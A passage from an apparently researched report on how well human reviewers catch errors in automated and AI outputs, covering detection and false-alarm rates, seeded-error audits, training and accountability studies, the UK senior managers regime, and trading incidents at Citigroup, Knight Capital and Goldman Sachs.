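| Someone who rejects 6.1% at random | 6.1% | 6.1% | about 1 | about 60 | 93.9% |
| Lenient A | 33% | 1% | about 7 | about 10 | 98.4% |
| Strict A | 85% | 20% | about 17 | 196 | 78.7% |
| Someone who approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100% |

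Approval rates alone therefore cannot show whether a reviewer is rubber-stamping. The random rejecter has the same approval rate as A, and A, who catches seven errors, looks more like a rubber stamp than B because A approves more outputs. The approval rate equals 1 − [πH + (1 − π)F], where π is the share of outputs that are wrong, H is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. When π is 2%, raising the detection rate from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by only two points, while raising the false-alarm rate over the same range lowers it by 98 points.

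The theory also shows why a reasonable person might set a high threshold when errors are rare. To minimise total cost, a reviewer should reject an output only if the evidence is more than this many times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one:

(1 − π) ÷ π × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

If 2% of outputs are wrong and a miss does as much harm as a false alarm, a reviewer should reject an output only when the evidence is at least 49 times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a correct one. If a miss does 49 times as much harm as a false alarm, this threshold falls to 1. But the consequences for the reviewer may differ from those for the firm or the customer. Colleagues complain about a false alarm the same day, while a missed error may surface years later and be blamed on someone else. The reviewer then has a reason to set the threshold higher than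 is best for everyone else.

Asking reviewers to be stricter lowers their threshold for rejecting, but raising their sensitivity, or ability to tell unsafe actions from safe ones, usually requires better evidence or more time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists badly designed interfaces, too little viewing time and gaps in training among the reasons people miss relevant cues. The two kinds of improvement can be measured separately, as an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) shows. In it, 80 volunteers approved or denied actions proposed by an AI agent. Those who saw an ordinary approval prompt rejected 45% of the unsafe actions and 8.3% of the legitimate ones. Those who saw an explanation of the action's combined effect with earlier steps rejected 75.8% and 14.2%. Treating each group as a single reviewer, sensitivity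 was about 1.3 with the ordinary prompt and 1.8 with the explanation, so the second group was better at identifying unsafe actions as well as more willing to reject.

### Other signs of rubber-stamping

A very short review time can show that a case wasn't properly reviewed. If an officer approves 100 loan applications in 20 minutes, each gets 12 seconds, which isn't enough to read a file. A longer time is much weaker evidence that the review was proper, since the officer may have been reading the wrong page or answering the phone. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw a complete log of the agent's steps took a median of 38.6 seconds and approved 32.5% of unsafe actions. Those with the better display took 33.2 seconds and approved 24.2%, although the difference in approvals could be due to chance. Faster review isn't a reliable sign of quality either. In *Overseeing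 Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but their final answers weren't meaningfully more accurate. Asking reviewers how sure they are is a poor substitute for checking their decisions.

Override patterns are more informative if the firm checks whether the overrides were right. Of A's 61 rejections, 12 (about 20%) were justified. Of B's 50, one (2%) was, which matches the error rate across all outputs. An auditor could expose B by examining those 50 cases, but still wouldn't know how many errors A had approved. And a reviewer who never overrides anything leaves no rejections to examine. To estimate how many errors reviewers approve, the auditor needs a random sample of approvals. The sample must be large, because only 8 of A's 939 approved outputs are wrong.

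Counting overrides can also misrepresent how well reviewers spot errors. The experts in *EduPanel* marked 44% of planted errors as doubtful, compared with 10% of correct outputs, so they could often tell the difference. When allowed to revise their own ratings after seeing the system's, they changed 21% of ratings where the system was wrong and 17% where it was right. Someone who saw only the revisions would conclude that the experts had barely noticed the errors. A firm should therefore record both what reviewers doubted and what they changed. A gap between the two may mean that reviewers lack the authority or incentive to act, or that the form makes changes tedious.

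The most direct test is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases. Airport security services have long done this by projecting fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. A firm can count how many seeded errors the reviewer catches and estimate false alarms from cases it knows to be correct. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* used such a test on doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients. They missed on average two thirds of the erroneous drafts, which could not have been learned from their approval rates.

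*Counting the Bandages* notes that seeded errors can overstate detection, presumably because mistakes invented for a test are often more obvious than those the software makes. Reviewers may also check more carefully when they know a test is under way. The firm has to withdraw any seeded error that reviewers miss before it reaches a customer or a market, and it needs to seed enough errors to estimate the detection rate with useful precision.

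Adding many seeded errors also changes how reviewers judge outputs. In a study of 290 users of a medical image-labelling app, Epping and colleagues varied the share of cancerous cells among those on which users received immediate feedback, while keeping it at 20% among the unlabelled cells. When 20% of the feedback cells were cancerous, individual users missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled set. When half were, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms. A firm that seeds heavily during an audit may therefore measure a higher detection rate than its reviewers reach on normal days. It could also use the effect deliberately, by giving reviewers regular practice with feedback on sets of outputs that contain a higher share of errors.

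A firm can measure how often reviewers catch wrong outputs only if it knows which outputs were wrong. This is easy to establish for a trade above a position limit, but harder when the output is a matter of judgement. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring software that selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which counts as unfair under one numerical standard, but the reviewer may reasonably judge that the difference doesn't reflect unfairness. If the reviewer accepts the selection, an auditor can't call this automation bias without settling what the right answer was. Investment advice raises the same problem because two competent advisers may disagree about whether a portfolio suits a client. In such cases, a firm can plant errors that nearly everyone would recognise, such as recommending a risky fund to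 someone who needs the money next month, but it will learn little about how reviewers handle closer calls.

### When review improves on the software

Even a reviewer who catches errors may introduce others. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone. The shortfall against the better one was 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23). It was 0.27 (g = −0.27) in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as reviewers usually do when they approve or reject an output.

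The average combines two opposite results. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The finding is directly relevant to human approval because in over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

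This early result came mostly from studies of older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022–23. The loss has since reappeared in studies of generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments. Across the 54 that also tested the AI alone, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without outliers. Combinations did relatively better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but that comparison is exploratory and doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

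These averages don't settle whether a bank should employ reviewers, because a bank may care much more about some errors than others. Delaying a legitimate payment by an hour, for example, is a small loss compared with sending a fraudulent payment that can't be recovered. The software in the earlier example is right in 98% of cases, but after reviewer A catches 12 errors and rejects 49 correct outputs, only 94.3% of the final decisions are right. Although A lowers accuracy, A is still worth having, leaving aside salary, if an average missed error costs more than about four times as much as a false alarm.

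The experiments also differ from ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that much of the empirical research uses artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of oversight. A volunteer who judges hotel reviews for an hour doesn't know local businesses as a loan officer does, and doesn't have a queue of loan applications to get through.

Review seems to work best when the reviewer has information that the software lacks. In medical dictation, for example, *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was in the room knows what was said, and errors were common enough to keep reviewers alert. A loan officer who has only the score and the data behind it is in a much weaker position to catch errors.

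Sending people the cases where the software is least reliable also helps. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check the factual accuracy of AI outputs. Choosing between human and AI ratings based on the AI's confidence gave better results than using either alone. The researchers also gave the human raters an AI assistant. The raters relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, confidence and explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. A bank could apply this by letting loan officers read the applicant's documents and record a view before they see the score.

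## Do licences, training and personal liability make reviewers better?

Certification could make someone a better reviewer by teaching them, giving them practice or making them answer for mistakes. Researchers have tested all three, but mostly on pilots, doctors and students rather than on people who supervise financial software.

### What an exam changes

The best evidence that a financial qualification affects behaviour comes from a 2010 change to the American exam for investment advisers, which shifted some coverage from rules and ethics to technical material. *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers who had passed different versions of the exam but worked for the same employer in the same location and year. Those who had passed the version with more on rules and ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. The study covered nearly 1.2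 million advisers and financial representatives, according to Insurance Journal's *Teaching Ethics* (2019).

A drop in misconduct doesn't show that people have become better at detecting errors. An adviser who sells an unsuitable fund for the commission usually knows what is wrong with the sale, whereas a reviewer has to find out what is wrong with the software's recommendation. In an announcement from MIT Sloan, Sutherland suggested that ethics training makes advisers value their reputation more and feel worse about misconduct. Both effects might make a reviewer more willing to reject a doubtful portfolio, but neither helps the reviewer tell which portfolios are wrong. The advisers who passed the newer exam had studied more technical material, so they may even have been better at spotting technical faults, though the study didn't measure this.

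The study also found that advisers who had passed the version of the exam with more on ethics were more likely to leave employers that were experiencing scandals, and that such departures predicted future scandals. Some of these advisers had presumably noticed trouble and acted on it, which is closer to supervision, although leaving a firm doesn't protect its customers. Every adviser in the comparison had passed some version of the exam, so the study is evidence about what an exam should cover, not about whether licensed advisers do better than unlicensed ones.

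### Experience and expertise

Experienced people tend to resist bad advice from software better than beginners, but the advantage can take a long time to appear. In a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced radiologists rated only 24.8% of cases correctly when the suggestion was wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Beginners scored five percentage points lower. Very experienced radiologists did much better than beginners but still got more than half of these cases wrong.

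A smaller experiment found a larger benefit from training. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) on written breast-imaging cases. Residents at the higher of two training levels had about one-tenth the odds of automation bias of those at the lower level (odds ratio 0.09). With so few residents, the true effect could be much smaller.

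In the simulator study described earlier, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 professional pilots and found that the more experienced ones were more likely to miss failures that came without a warning. Experience seems to have made this kind of error more common. A pilot with thousands of uneventful hours has had more time to learn that the automation usually works.

Experts also find large errors more easily than small ones. In *EduPanel*, they caught 29% of planted errors of two points on the rating scale, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. This supports the concern that tests with planted errors overstate how well reviewers detect real ones when the planted errors are too obvious.

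Expertise can raise the false-alarm rate too. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), experienced tutors and people without tutoring experience judged how tutors had praised their students, with advice from an AI system. The experienced tutors often overrode correct advice. The non-tutors followed the advice more consistently, which made them more accurate overall because the AI was usually right.

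Whether a firm should prefer the expert depends on how much missed errors and false alarms cost. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. An expert who catches 80% of the errors but rejects 10% of the correct outputs stops 16 errors and raises 98 false alarms. A novice who catches 40% and rejects 2% stops 8 errors and raises about 20 false alarms. The expert stops eight more errors but raises 78 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if an average missed error costs at least about ten times as much as a false alarm.

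Experts also need time to use what they know. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, followed 20 professionals as they worked with AI. Experts more often broke the task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often copied the output or checked it superficially. Ways of working that preserved people's understanding tended to leave more of the task unfinished. A bank that hires qualified reviewers but sets their daily quota by the speed of its fastest clerk may leave them too little time to use their expertise.

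### Training on the software's faults

General training about AI doesn't fully protect people from its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

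Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some faulty ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20. These averages include three cases in which both groups had good advice, so if the whole loss came from the three faulty cases, it averaged about 28 points per case.

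The doctors could choose whether to use the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial shows that trained people remain vulnerable to faulty advice. It can't show how much the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. A trial could measure that by randomly assigning the course and then giving everyone the same faulty advice.

Training may help more when it covers the exact mistakes people have to find. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested a course on telling real photographs from AI-generated ones. Analysts without experience in digital forensics gained the most accuracy, about 9 percentage points. Before the course, analysts with more than a year of forensic experience were no more accurate than those with less than a year (73.9% and 74.5%).

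Teaching reviewers about a system's faults can also mislead them. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), researchers taught people the patterns in an LLM's failures and asked them to predict which questions it would get wrong. Their predictions improved in ten academic subjects but got worse in four. For example, a loan officer who learns that a scoring system is unreliable for self-employed applicants might start to trust it too much for everyone else.

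Telling people to check an automated aid is less effective than teaching them how they are likely to fail. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simulated aircraft with a computerised aid, either alone or in pairs. The aid gave six wrong instructions, and the students could have detected each one from gauges that were always right. The researchers told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and a second group that they must. They told a third group that they must verify, and also explained errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them.

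| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six | Equivalent detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| "You can verify" | 3.84 | 36% |
| "You must verify" | 3.31 | 45% |
| Explanation of both errors, with an instruction to verify | 2.59 | 57% |

Only the explanation made a statistically significant difference, and it didn't reduce errors of omission. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction didn't help, and neither did adding a second crew member. Many supervision rules resemble the treatments that failed, since they require a person to review the output, tick a box or get another signature.

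Seeing an automated aid fail can work better than being warned that it might. In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. All of them knew the aid might be wrong, but only some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. That group later checked significantly more of the evidence behind its diagnoses, although the training didn't eliminate complacency.

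A companion experiment found that this kind of learning is narrow. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 23 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. They warned all the students that the aid could fail, and let half of them experience two missed alarms during training. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had practised. At the next missed alarm, the figures were 22% and 18%, so experiencing one failure during the test had almost eliminated the difference.

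Practice with missed alarms did not, however, help the students reject a wrong diagnosis. About three quarters followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had already looked at all the information needed to prove it wrong. Traders who have practised with missed alarms could likewise still believe a wrong explanation of why an algorithm is losing money, so their training would have to include wrong explanations as well as missed alarms.

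Both experiments were small. In the second, the students took the test during the same four-hour session as the training, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit would last until a supervisor's next annual assessment. Regular seeded errors could keep the experience fresh and would also show whether it had faded.

### Making reviewers accountable

The effect of accountability depends on what people have to answer for. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students again did a simulated flying task with an imperfect aid. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than those who were not accountable. Accountability for narrower goals, such as responding quickly, didn't bring the same benefit. A firm that judges reviewers by how fast they clear a queue is therefore holding them accountable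 for the wrong thing.

Accountability can also make up for less reliable software. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable.

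When Mosier and colleagues tested professional pilots, however, making some of them accountable had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or they may have felt accountable because they were already careful. Professional pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so the experiment may have added little to their sense of responsibility. The same could be true of a senior trader, but not of a junior analyst who clears alerts.

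Accountable people may also try to please whoever judges them. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla point out in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that anticipating a third party's preferences can lead to worse decisions. For example, a loan officer whose manager trusts the credit score can defend a bad loan if the score supported it, but takes all the blame if the loan went against the score.

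### The record of the UK regime

The UK's senior managers and certification regime is a large test of personal accountability, though it wasn't designed as an experiment. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) surveyed banks and insurers after more than four years of the regime. Of those that responded, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said it had improved behaviour in the industry.

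The PRA was asking firms it regulates about its own rules, and it advised caution about the results. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered less than 10% of the 1,500 institutions under the regime. The small sample matters less, since 120 well-chosen firms can represent 1,500 quite well if they answer candidly.

In a separate survey, the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank employees whether senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. In 2019, 66% agreed, up from 58% in 2016. This is better evidence because the employees were judging other people, but the survey had no comparison group and the mix of employees surveyed changed over time.

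The regime's figures on discipline and approvals are hard to interpret. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 104 notifications of disciplinary action against certified staff and 16 against senior managers, which it considered modest. Few notifications could mean that staff behaved well, that firms missed misconduct, or that firms didn't report it. The PRA also received 1,360 applications for senior roles in the year to September 2020 and had never formally rejected one, but firms withdrew 98, some perhaps because they expected a refusal.

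Any improvement may also be concentrated among senior managers, who have the most to lose, while most people who review automated outputs are more junior. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and found that banks had become more cautious about risk. But Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* reports that the survey found less evidence of change among other staff.

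Interviews suggest that accountability produces both care and self-protection. Some interviewees described in Oxford Law Blogs (2024) saw more conscientious decisions and clearer documentation, while others complained that managers "lawyer up" and avoid risk. Reviewers of automated decisions might protect themselves by rejecting more outputs, which would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. They might equally approve the same outputs and write longer notes.

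Researchers disagree about how much the regime's weak enforcement matters. Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, argues that inconsistent messages and hesitant application have limited the regime's effect on banking culture. *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025) concludes that the lack of enforcement seems to matter little, except as a signal. None of this research measures whether anyone became better at catching an algorithm's errors.

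### Blame without control

Naming a supervisor can also make matters worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because taking the blame protects the system and the organisation behind it.

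One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice. They made serious mistakes, but the design of the automation and the training had helped to put them in that position. Much of the public discussion still concentrated on the pilots.

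A certified approver at a trading firm could end up in a similar position. If the firm allows ten minutes to review each update, an approver might sign one with a fault that would have taken an hour to find. The signature identifies the approver, but the decision to allow only ten minutes may not be recorded anywhere. Disciplining the approver would look like accountability, but the next approver would still have the same time limit.

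Defenders of personal liability reply that it gives firms a reason to pay for real supervision. Suppose an extra reviewer costs £80,000 a year and reduces the annual chance of a £5 million loss from 3% to 2%. The reviewer saves the firm an average of £50,000 a year, so the firm has no financial reason to hire one. If the loss would also bring £5 million in penalties for the firm and its managers, the average saving rises to £100,000 and the reviewer is worth hiring. But if regulators impose those penalties after only half of such losses, the saving falls to £75,000, which is again less than the reviewer costs.

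Some evidence supports this reply. Firms told the Prudential Regulation Authority that the regime had led to better handovers between senior staff, clearer board responsibilities and better training in compliance and ethics. A reviewer could not have made these organisational improvements alone. The evaluation doesn't report that firms hired more reviewers or gave them more time.

Both arguments can be right because they apply to different people. Liability is most useful when it falls on someone who sets the budget, staffing and deadlines. UK senior managers have a duty to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is controlled effectively, so they are better candidates for liability than the people who approve individual outputs. If reviewers are also liable, the firm should at least record how much time and information they had, and whether they had asked for more.

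### Certified and uncertified reviewers

No published study appears to have given the same automated financial outputs to certified and uncertified reviewers and compared what they caught. The nearest equivalents are in medicine. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* compared trainees with fully trained clinicians, both making diagnoses with help from an AI system. Overall, 62.5% of diagnoses were right when the system was right and 40% when it was wrong. The two groups differed significantly in how they responded to right and wrong suggestions, and inexperienced clinicians benefited most from the system.

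Clinicians who have completed their training also have more years of practice, so even this comparison can't isolate the effect of a qualification. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified traders would have the same problem. A better test would borrow the method of Kowaleski and colleagues and give identical seeded errors to reviewers at the same firm who had passed an exam shortly before and shortly after its content changed. UK firms could also measure their reviewers' detection and false-alarm rates now and, if Parliament abolishes certification, again afterwards.

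## What happened when people supervised trading algorithms?

Supervisors have less time to act in trading than in advice or lending. Regulators have published detailed accounts of how some supervisors used that time. The most detailed is about Citigroup's London trading business, which sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake on the morning of 2 May 2022.

### The Citigroup error

A trader made the original error. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The tool that normally helped build the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the desk's order system. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader entered 58 million in the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created sell orders worth $444 billion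 in 349 stocks across 13 countries.

The trader did check the total, but only in a field that was wrong. That field should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. Because the price feed was down, the software used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of the warnings as hard blocks and the rest as soft blocks. The trader could click "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and overrode the soft warnings without scrolling down. One soft block applied to the value of the whole basket of shares, but it was at the bottom of the list, and without the price feed its message gave no figure.

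These warnings were unusual, because a $58 million basket spread over 349 stocks averages about $166,000 an order, and the soft block on a single order was $50 million. But the trader would have had to read the warnings to realise this.

The FCA rightly criticises the design of the pop-up, since traders won't read 711 lines in the middle of a trade. But poor design doesn't explain why the trader then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up, which displayed the value of the remaining orders. That value was about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell, so displaying the right number was evidently not enough to prevent the error.

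Habit may be part of the explanation. In a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader closed a pop-up and later said that traders often received it because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. If traders had stopped reading the warnings, the bank had little chance of finding out.

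### How much the blocks stopped

Summaries of the case disagree about how much the hard blocks stopped, and some give $255 billion. The FCA's breakdown resolves this.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444bn |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Sent on after the trader clicked "OK" | 291 | $196bn |
| Not accepted by the electronic trading system | 7 | $7bn |
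| Passed to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189bn |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163bn |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders. The $255 billion figure also includes the seven orders that the trading system didn't accept because data was missing and markets were closed for the holiday. Some of them might have gone through on an ordinary working day.

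The hard blocks checked each order separately and cancelled any worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares. Citigroup's New York desk had also used a hard block on the value of a whole basket since May 2013, but the London desk had no such block. The London desk did have a block that compared each order with the stock's normal daily trading, but applied it only to orders sent by another route. Either block would have stopped all of these orders.

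Citigroup added both within two weeks. It set the new basket limit at $4 billion, about 69 times the size of the intended sale. If a trader mistakenly multiplied an order of that size by 50, the limit would not catch it, and the bank would again depend on its other limits or on someone noticing.

The algorithm's pace also limited the damage. It was designed to spread each order over the day in line with usual trading volume, so it sold the shares in small pieces. It sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes, or roughly $100 million a minute. If the trader had chosen a method that sent the whole order at once, cancelling it 14 minutes later might have been useless.

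### Who was watching

Two teams were supposed to notice such an error while the orders were trading. One, which monitored trades by the bank's own desks, was understaffed, with a post vacant for a year. Because of planned leave, it handed its duties at 08:48 to a desk that normally looked after clients' orders.

Eight minutes later, 284 alerts reached the covering desk within six seconds, one for each order above $25 million. According to the PRA, the screen clearly showed that they all came from a single trader. The person covering didn't escalate them. One index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes. Staff on the desk rang other traders and searched the newswires to find out why, while also answering clients who were asking the same question.

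The other team monitored the whole bank for signs of disorderly trading. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about orders that the trading system had suspended for sending too many messages. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

By then the trader had long since dealt with the problem. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The screen should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose. Instead it showed a growing $800 million bet that they would fall. The trader went back to the order system, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10:30.

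Unlike the monitors, the trader had an expectation of what the position should be and a figure from a separate system to compare it with. But the timing was lucky, because the trader was checking something else. If the sales had continued at the same average pace until the monitoring team's email, the bank would have sold about another $2 billion of shares.

The mistake cost Citigroup $48 million. The two UK regulators together fined it almost £62 million. BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024) announced a fine of nearly €13 million on a German sister company for inadequate trading limits and controls against erroneous orders.

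The case is a test of dismissible warnings and live monitoring. It provides little evidence about how well people judge an algorithm's advice, because the algorithm gave none and only carried out an instruction to sell, as designed. The FCA's notice also doesn't state whether the trader or the monitors held certificates, so the case can't show whether certified staff do better.

### Earlier incidents at the same bank

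In May 2021 a Citigroup algorithm malfunctioned and sent an exchange about 600 orders a second in a single stock. Citigroup noticed the problem later than the exchange did. Its staff cancelled the parent order 18 minutes after the exchange noticed, by which time the system had generated 1,066,493 orders.

The PRA traced this to a change four months earlier. The bank had asked its technology team to switch off a duplicate check, and a software bug switched off several others too, including the one meant to catch repeated orders. The monitoring staff relied on alerts from that check, so they received none.

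Staff can also do harm by responding correctly to one alert. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, which would have moved them between accounts without affecting the market. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. The monitoring desk saw the rejected purchase, split it and sent the first part back, but didn't see the rejected sale until the closing auction was over. The bank bought 2 million shares with no matching sale, pushed up the price and lost $2.7 million. The monitoring software didn't link the two orders or rank alerts by size, so staff worked through them in sequence.

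### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares, suffered a much larger loss on 1 August 2012. This time the problem started in the software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight prepared its order router, which sends orders to exchanges, for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for small investors' orders.

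The router still contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares traded, so it could stop once it had filled the original order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and didn't retest the old code. In 2012 its programmers reused Power Peg's old activation signal for the new program.

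This would have been harmless if Knight had replaced the old code everywhere. But a technician installed the new code on only seven of the router's eight servers. No colleague checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. On the eighth server, the signal started Power Peg, which kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled them.

From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that could have warned them of the fault. The emails mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The fault was still in place when the market opened at 9:30.

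Senior staff saw almost immediately that a large position was building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to the router, so the orders continued. The monitoring screen raised no alerts and didn't display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them by heart. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where this one came from.

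The technology team tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then started to run Power Peg as well, which made the problem worse.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the trading. By then, its router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The unwanted positions cost Knight over $460 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses took the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

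Unlike the monitors at Citigroup, Knight's senior staff noticed the problem early, but they had no quick way to find its source and no rule for what to do in the meantime. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting the router at 9:35 would have interrupted customers' orders, and an engineer who believes the repair is a minute away has a reason to wait. A rule that sets a time or loss limit takes that decision away from the person under pressure.

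Knight's chief executive also signed the yearly certificate that the market access rule requires. The March 2012 certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive and eight senior employees who had signed supporting certificates believed the controls did comply.

Their confidence rested on weak reviews, in which staff had listed Knight's existing controls and checked that they worked but hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market, and it responded by fixing that particular problem. Knight already had a suitable safeguard, since some of its trading strategies shut down automatically when losses passed a limit. But like Citigroup, it hadn't extended that safeguard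 to the part of the business that failed.

### Hard blocks, soft blocks and monitors compared

A hard block works only while people leave it in place. In August 2013 Goldman Sachs mistakenly sent exchanges about 16,000 mispriced options orders. According to the SEC, the bank's circuit breakers blocked messages when the rate got too high, but an employee lifted them. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that the employee worked in the unit that monitored the bank's trading systems, believed he had the authority, and went ahead because no one objected.

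*SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, SEC Actions' summary of the case, says that control staff repeatedly lifted the circuit breakers before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards. Goldman faced a possible loss of $500 million, which fell to about $38 million because many trades were cancelled or repriced, something other firms can't count on.

The table compares the four large malfunctions and order errors.

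| Incident | Automatic blocks | Warnings and monitors | What ended it | Duration | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | None tied to the growing position | Staff ignored 97 emails, then saw the position at the open | Knight stopped the orders after a failed repair | About 45 minutes | Over $460m |
| Goldman, 2013 | Worked until staff lifted them | A monitor removed the blocks | Goldman halted and cancelled orders; later corrections cut the loss | Trades soon after the open | About $38m |
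| Citigroup, 2021 | A bug had disabled them | No alerts; the exchange noticed | Staff cancelled the parent order | About 30 minutes | No figure in the PRA's account |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Cancelled $248bn and suspended $163bn | The trader dismissed warnings; monitors didn't escalate alerts | The trader cancelled | Just under 14 minutes | $48m |

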